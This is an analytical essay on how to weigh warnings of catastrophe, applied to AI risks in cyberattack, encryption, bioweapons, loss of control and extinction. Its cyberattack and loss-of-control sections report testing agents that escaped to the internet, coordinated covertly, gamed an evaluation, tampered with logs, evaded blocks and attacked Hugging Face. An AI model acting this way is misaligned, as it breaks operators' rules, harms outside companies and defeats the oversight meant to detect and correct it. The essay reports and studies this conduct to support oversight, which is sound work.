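A list of warnings that proved correct is just as selective. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes about hazards that governments could have acted on sooner. Someone who read only those volumes might conclude that people who issue warnings are nearly always right.

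### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They collected 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had described as a false alarm.

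They confirmed a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk didn't exist. To judge the evidence, they used reviews by international bodies where there were any, then national reviews, then journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
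| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators didn't act | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other confirmed false alarms were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the long reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned. The blight returned but did much less damage than before.

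Twenty-eight supposed false alarms were real risks, including acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming. Readers should therefore check the entries on a list of failed warnings before counting them.

The count of 4 false warnings in 88 doesn't measure how often warnings in general are false, though. Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a handful of books by critics of regulation, so the 88 are a sample of complaints about warnings. The definition also excludes some obvious false alarms, such as the scare about vaccines and autism, because no regulator acted on it. And a harmless product can stay in the "uncertain" group indefinitely, because it is hard to prove that something never causes harm.

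The share of warnings that count as false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or confirmed false alarms, 4 were false, or 12.5 per cent. If all 11 unregulated alarms also count as false, the share rises to 15 in 43, or 35 per cent. That overcounts false alarms, since one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women, but it shows how little can be concluded from the figure of 4.

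A risk classed as "real" may also have been exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. The federal research programme that found this damage found no known harm to most forests, so a campaigner who had predicted widespread forest destruction would still be counted as right. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study could label even non-existent risks as real. For example, the study sometimes treated a claimed statistical association as proof of cause.

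Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that people could try. They also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, but their method can't show this because they didn't collect ignored warnings in the same way.

### Why nobody can observe an extinction

A list of predictions of human extinction will never include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. This is true whether the danger was tiny or enormous.

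Imagine 200 planets, each of which invents a dangerous technology. On 100 of them the technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and on the other 100 a 50 per cent chance. About 99 of the safer planets and 50 of the more dangerous ones survive. Historians on all the surviving planets can truthfully write that every prediction of extinction has failed, even though about a third of those planets had faced a 50 per cent chance of it.

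Survival is still some evidence of safety. A historian who knew these numbers would have started with a 50 per cent chance of living on a safer planet, and could now raise it to 99 in 149, or about 66 per cent. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people who look back on their own survival tend to underestimate the danger, but Teruji Thomas has since argued that the historical record isn't biased in this way.

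Disasters short of extinction are easier to learn from because they leave survivors who can describe them. After enough reactor accidents or epidemics, historians can estimate how often they happen and correct beliefs that were too optimistic. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make that correction.

Humanity's long survival is also mostly evidence about old dangers. People have lived with volcanoes and asteroids for roughly 300,000 years, so those probably don't wipe out a species like ours very often. But people have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and with capable AI for only a few. Even the nuclear record is less reassuring than Mueller suggests, since John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

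The usual way to test forecasters is to define an event, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone, and describes a partial solution. A new project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, also asks AI systems to predict smaller AI disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check those predictions, and the results may help them judge the predictions about larger disasters. So far the systems have estimated the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

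### Forecasts that survival can't refute

Mueller ends by complaining about the 10 per cent forecast. If people are still here in a decade, he writes, AI alarmists will be free to say that they were "90 percent right". He is right that survival couldn't prove them wrong, though it would be silly of them to make that boast.

Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of human extinction this decade at 10 per cent while the other puts it at almost zero. If humanity survives the decade, that person's trust in the second forecaster should rise only from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. A single dry day is equally weak evidence against a weather forecaster who gave a 10 per cent chance of rain. But she makes hundreds of such forecasts, so people can check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days, and no such check is possible for extinction.

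So the only way to assess Hubinger's 10 per cent is to ask where it came from. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures are not based on any validated model or method. The estimates also vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. In another study, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The two groups answered different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The gap is an equally good reason to distrust Hubinger's figure and to distrust anyone who is sure that the chance is near zero.

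### Crying wolf

A forecaster's own failures are better evidence against his next forecast than other people's failures are. After two false alarms, villagers have good reason to ignore the boy who cried wolf, but they have learned little about wolves. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. He lost, which gave people reason to discount his later predictions of scarcity, but not Geoffrey Hinton's predictions about AI.

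The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said in 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. That charge is fair only if someone predicted that those systems would. Critics often cite demands for regulation instead, such as the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which contained no prediction of a catastrophe by any date. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that machines might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2043.

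But some campaigners have damaged their own credibility. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict safeguards for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations. Companies had already released models above that level without disaster. A precautionary proposal is not a failed prediction, but a threshold this low makes the next proposal easier to dismiss.

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) makes a more personal case against Tristan Harris, who campaigned against social media before he turned to AI. Harris was careless to publicise the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because it came from a survey question that only about 150 people answered. But the claim turned out to be roughly right. In AI Impacts' much larger survey later that year, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers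 put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on how the question was worded.

The next test of this kind will be *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It named 2027 as the most likely year for someone to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that 2027 was only six weeks away when he wrote, but in the passage he quotes, humanity dies in mid-2030. Palladium notes that the authors' median dates for general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2032. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be only slight evidence against their forecasts, but it would be strong evidence if 2035 also passed uneventfully.

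Sceptics have track records too. Alexander says in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that, with each new generation of OpenAI's models since 2019, Pinker has doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027* and is not a neutral judge of Pinker. But anyone who did make that forecast was wrong several times, and deserves less trust about what AI will be able to do next. Pinker's arguments about whether a more capable AI would harm anyone don't depend on his forecasting record.

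## Tests that separate overstatement from real risk

A record of failed warnings is weak evidence about whether a particular new warning is right. Anyone judging the new warning has to look at the evidence and at who is offering it. The six episodes from the missile gap to climate change suggest six tests, though each test would have misled people in at least one of them.

### Six tests

1. Evidence from people who do not gain. Exxon had no reason to want global warming, but its scientists forecast it anyway. The test asks for evidence because opinion isn't enough: the CIA had no missiles to buy and still believed in the missile gap.
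2. A stated causal path. Someone who sets out each step from the present to the disaster lets other people check the steps. Biologists could test whether altered bacteria caused disease because Berg's committee had said what it feared. Speakers often leave this part out. In the podcast arguments about AI that Koçak and colleagues analysed, guests left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with about a tenth of their factual ones.
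3. Dated predictions that can fail. The missile forecasts gave numbers for mid-1961, and by then satellites could photograph the launchers. A prediction that something "could" happen never quite fails.
4. Warnings that cost the speaker. Berg put off his own experiment, while the Air Force stood to get more missiles.
5. Estimates revised in both directions. People who follow the evidence will sometimes find that they were too alarmed and sometimes that they weren't alarmed enough. Climate scientists dropped their highest emissions scenario, but they had also underestimated the rise in sea level.
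6. A remedy that fits the danger. In 2009 some vaccine contracts took effect when a virus had spread widely enough, however mild it was.

The table gives a rough judgement of the main alarm in each episode. "Yes" means that the alarm passed the test.

| Test | Missile gap | Recombinant DNA | Y2K | 2009 influenza | Covid-19 | Climate change | Where the test would have misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
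| Evidence from people who do not gain | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2009 influenza: early figures from Mexican doctors made the virus look too deadly |
| A stated causal path | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missile gap: the path was clear, but the missiles didn't exist |
| Dated predictions that held up | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Y2K: repairs prevented some of the predicted failures |
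| Warnings that cost the speaker | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Recombinant DNA: the scientists were sincere but mistaken |
| Estimates revised in both directions | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Missile gap: the agencies had already lowered their estimates, so the 1960 forecast looked careful |
| A remedy that fits the danger | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Covid-19: some restrictions were hard to justify, but the disease was deadly |
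| *How the danger turned out* | *Greatly overstated* | *Mostly overstated* | *Real in software, overstated in chips* | *Real, but milder than planners feared* | *Real* | *Real, with some exaggerated forecasts* | |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. If "Yes" counts as one point and "Partly" as half, recombinant DNA gets 3.5 points and the 2009 pandemic 2.5, although only the pandemic killed anyone. The biologists earned their points for honesty and sensible proposals, which are not evidence that their bacteria were dangerous. A warning that hurts the speaker's own interests, or a willingness to revise, is a reason to trust the speaker, and a well-fitted remedy is a reason to support the policy. To judge the danger itself, people need independent evidence, a causal path that holds up when checked, and predictions that come true.

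Tests drawn from six episodes will fit those episodes fairly well, but the table doesn't show how well they would work on a seventh.

### How much an interest weakens a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a speaker's interest should matter. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose that 5 per cent of alleged dangers are real, and that a certain speaker warns about 90 per cent of the real ones. He also warns about some of the others, perhaps because he gains from alarm. The chance that a danger is real, given his warning, is:

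(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × chance that he would warn anyway)

The sum is easier to follow with 1,000 alleged dangers, of which 50 are real.

| | Would warn 60% of the time anyway | Would warn 10% of the time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 50 real dangers | 45 | 45 |
| Warnings about the 950 false ones | 570 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 45 in 615, about 7% | 45 in 140, about 32% |

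The first speaker's warning raises the probability only from 5 to 7 per cent, so listeners are right to give it little weight, but it doesn't lower the probability. Even a warning from someone who gives one 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the danger is real, would leave the probability at 5 per cent. A critic who proves that a company head would have raised the alarm in any case has shown that the warning is worthless as evidence, but must still argue separately that the danger is small.

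An independent second warning adds strong evidence. If another speaker of the more careful kind examines the danger separately and also warns, the probability rises from 32 to about 81 per cent. If she has only read the first speaker's essay and trusts him, it stays at 32. Many people who warn about AI know one another and read the same papers, so a letter with a hundred signatures is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations.

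### Cyberattack

The best-documented AI danger is that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, will break into computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well they find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what its models could do, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes agents communicating through Artifactory, an internal store from which OpenAI let them install software. They began leaving notes for one another there during training runs in May, and later that month they used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July agents began writing messages in the names of its directories, and within hours more than 50 had found the new message board. About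 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments posted there, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation because many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that within four hours they had developed a cheat for all of ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents went to Hugging Face and another company, Modal, to look for solutions. Some agents refused tasks on ethical grounds, and others carried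 on in their place.

This evidence comes partly from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt then studied the agents' behaviour during six days of work at OpenAI, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. OpenAI also exposed itself to lawsuits and regulation by admitting that its models had attacked another company, though it might like people to think they are powerful.

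The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models but doesn't sell them, has found that the length of the hacking tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months. In one of its simulations, an OpenAI model with its cyber protections switched off sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. There has been harm outside laboratories too. Gongora, in *Digital security*, reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, blamed AI for enabling a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham's claim suggests that people can use AI to attack a government without any agent disobeying its instructions.

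Amodei's September warning goes well beyond this evidence. His forecast has a date, since a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet would have to appear within 6 to 12 months, by September 2027. But he said only that it *could* happen, so if it doesn't, he can say that he was describing a possibility. A better test would have named a smaller event and a probability, such as a 50 per cent chance that agents shut down a national payment system by the same date. The step from one company's servers to the whole internet is also very large, and the people defending those servers can use AI too.

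### Encryption

A warning about encryption in late 2026 should be much easier to check. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on how easy it is to multiply two huge prime numbers and how extraordinarily hard it is to recover them from the result. A powerful enough quantum computer could recover them, as could anyone who found a mathematical shortcut. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published replacements, known as post-quantum standards.

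AI had already found some weaknesses in encryption that summer. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic said neither attack affected any system in use.

On 30 November, after a weekend of speculation that frightened cryptocurrency investors, Anthropic published four more papers. An unreleased version of Claude had helped find a quantum method for attacking the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The method is faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that at normal key sizes the method would need far more computing power than the best existing attacks, which are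 already impractical.

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its headline from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm and said the announcement had scared people for no reason. His phrase is a roughly accurate description of the papers' practical effect, but Anthropic had said much the same itself. Anthropic had also become less confident in the type of mathematics that the new standards use and more confident in a simpler type. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, made the fairer complaint that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public.

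Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones, issued a more serious warning. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, and called them a "significant threat" alongside quantum computing. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, a joint statement by the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, security researcher Steve Povolny argues that the two statements address different questions. Spies can store encrypted data now and read it when a method becomes available, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still matters for secrets that must be kept for decades.

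Large technology companies urged everyone to upgrade that night. "Do not ignore this," wrote Matthew Prince, the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, in a post quoted in The Straits Times article *‘Do not ignore this’*. He said he had been briefed but couldn't give details. Asked what was affected, he said to assume anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current encryption, and that these were unrelated to Anthropic's four papers. The companies would not publish their methods.

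The public cannot yet check these warnings, and some of the organisations issuing them have something to gain. Cloudflare sells security, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. The NSA's warning is harder to explain by self-interest, because stronger encryption makes its own spying more difficult. A columnist for TechCentral.ie took the security warnings seriously, even though he says companies have made AI doom a selling point. He thinks competent AI is worth worrying about, whether or not it is conscious.

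OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Outsiders can check part of this by connecting to the companies' websites and seeing which encryption methods they offer. Once the most important systems have moved, the companies will have much less reason to keep secret any mathematical weakness they have found, and cryptographers can verify one by working through it. This will still be possible after the upgrade because changing encryption methods doesn't alter the mathematics of RSA, whereas Y2K repairs removed the faulty code and made it hard to judge afterwards how dangerous it had been. If the companies still refuse to show a weakness to anyone independent after the upgrade, critics will have good reason to say they inflated the threat.

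The remedy also fits the danger. In June, the US government had told its agencies to upgrade their most sensitive systems against quantum computers by the end of 2030 or 2031. The upgrade doesn't protect any AI company from competition.

### Biological weapons

Another fear is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested part of this in a randomised trial. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the central tasks, as did about 7 per cent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

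The trial is good evidence against the claim that the AI models of mid-2025 let anyone make a virus. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because only about nine people in the whole trial completed the central tasks, too few to detect a moderate benefit. Models have improved a lot since then, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial of 2026 models. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked and might gain more from expert advice.

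The causal path for this danger is fairly clear. Someone has to want to cause an epidemic, then obtain the materials, make the virus and spread it. Hong and colleagues tested one step with a safe substitute, much as Rowe and Martin did when they fed altered bacteria to mice. Other researchers could repeat the trial with each new generation of models and revise the estimate of the danger up or down. Meanwhile, governments could require companies that make DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences, which would be useful even if AI turned out not to help terrorists.

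### Loss of control

Operators lose control of an AI when it acts against their wishes and they can't stop it. OpenAI had a limited version of this problem for about two months. Its staff noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. They blocked the agents' access, but agents kept finding new ways out. Engadget reports that the people who dealt with Artifactory's breakdown in early July didn't know about the message board.

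Breakthrough Journal's "p(Doom) Is Stupid" argues that people have drawn far too much from such cases. It says that every high-profile incident has happened while developers were deliberately testing a model's limits. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products, set the agents tasks they couldn't solve, given them almost unlimited computing power and confined them in a poorly secured environment. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour in released models with reasonable safeguards. It compares the tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft until something fails.

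That is a good reason not to expect ChatGPT to start attacking companies, but it is less reassuring about what happens inside laboratories. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test. The agents had started leaving notes during ordinary training in May, well before the attack. Developers have to train and test a new model before they know which safeguards it needs, so the most dangerous period may come before any customer can use it.

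The essay also offers an explanation that doesn't involve agents having a will of their own. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, and the agents then applied the same tactics to new tasks. This is plausible, but it makes the problem look more likely to recur, because any developer who fails to notice cheating in training could produce agents like these. People do use the word "misalignment" loosely, both for a model that follows a harmful instruction and for one that disobeys a harmless one, and the essay calls the idea incoherent for that reason. But an agent that breaks its operators' rules and hides what it has done is a clear enough case of misalignment.

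Nobody has demonstrated the remaining steps to a permanent loss of control. Agents would have to keep running after their operators cut them off, steal or pay for computing power, and survive a determined effort to remove them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a similar gap in two scenarios where people lose control gradually, because every reaction makes matters worse and nobody mounts meaningful opposition. He thinks that real societies would resist, and that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before it arrived. But resistance can fail, as it did when OpenAI first tried to shut its agents out.

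Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. This fits the danger reasonably well because it gives people time to test the model, though it would fit badly if it also covered small developers with much weaker models.

### Extinction

The claim that AI could kill everyone does worst on these tests. Some insiders gave up jobs or risked a fortune to make it, which is good evidence that they believe it, but Berg also made a sacrifice for a warning that proved mistaken. No one has independently measured the danger, and the published explanations of how it would happen have large gaps.

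RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined three possible routes: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. It concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so;
- control over important physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it or didn't notice;
- the ability to keep itself running without human maintenance.

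Researchers can watch for some of these. An AI that still needs people to repair its power stations can't outlive them for long.

RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone. It considered climate change a plausible route because an AI might secretly make huge quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases. Breakthrough Journal asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. A partial answer is that warheads need plutonium or enriched uranium, while some of these gases need only a chemical plant. But the gases would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China, even though the quantities were tiny compared with what this scenario requires.

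The essay's larger objection is that extinction is the wrong standard. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be an unthinkable disaster even though RAND's study would classify it as survivable. The objection holds for most policy, because a government that wants to keep AI out of nuclear command or prevent another Hugging Face attack doesn't need to decide whether humanity would die out. Whether a disaster could cause extinction matters more for timing, because governments often tighten safety rules only after a disaster, and after an extinction it would be too late.

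The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at under 5 per cent. Harford reports that they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5 per cent. If both forecasts use the same definition of catastrophe, other causes such as nuclear war and viruses must account for at least 3.5 percentage points. These forecasters were trained on human writing, so their figures aren't an independent check on human opinion. In the interview where he defended Hubinger's figure, Hinton admitted that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

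### Whether outside evaluators would help

Much of the missing evidence is inside AI companies, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to work there permanently. The METR investigation is the best guide so far to what such evaluators could achieve. It gave the public a far more detailed account of the agents' behaviour than OpenAI had in July. But OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the inquiry to one week of a two-month incident and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI could also redact the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

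The investigators used AI models to help analyse the agents' records. Wijk said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and that their main problem was being "very credulous". Evaluators who can't read every record themselves may therefore rely on software with the same weaknesses as the software they are investigating.

METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. METR thinks each investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days OpenAI allowed.

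Critics such as Strom also expect the evaluators to be Anthropic's friends. The three people who investigated OpenAI work for organisations concerned about the dangers of AI, and one of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". A reader can reasonably discount that interpretation, but the basic facts are harder to discount because OpenAI confirmed many of them in its own report and had good reason to dispute any that were wrong.

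The missile gap suggests how to deal with this suspicion. Rival agencies came much closer to agreement once they could all study the same satellite photographs. AI companies could likewise admit some evaluators who expect little danger, show them the same records as the worried ones, and let both groups publish without permission. Congress could also make companies report serious incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting is still voluntary.

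Evaluators with that kind of access could count how often agents break their rules and check whether safeguards stop them. If they could also read internal messages, they could look for an equivalent of the Exxon memos. They couldn't test a system that nobody has built yet, so forecasts of extinction would still depend mostly on argument.
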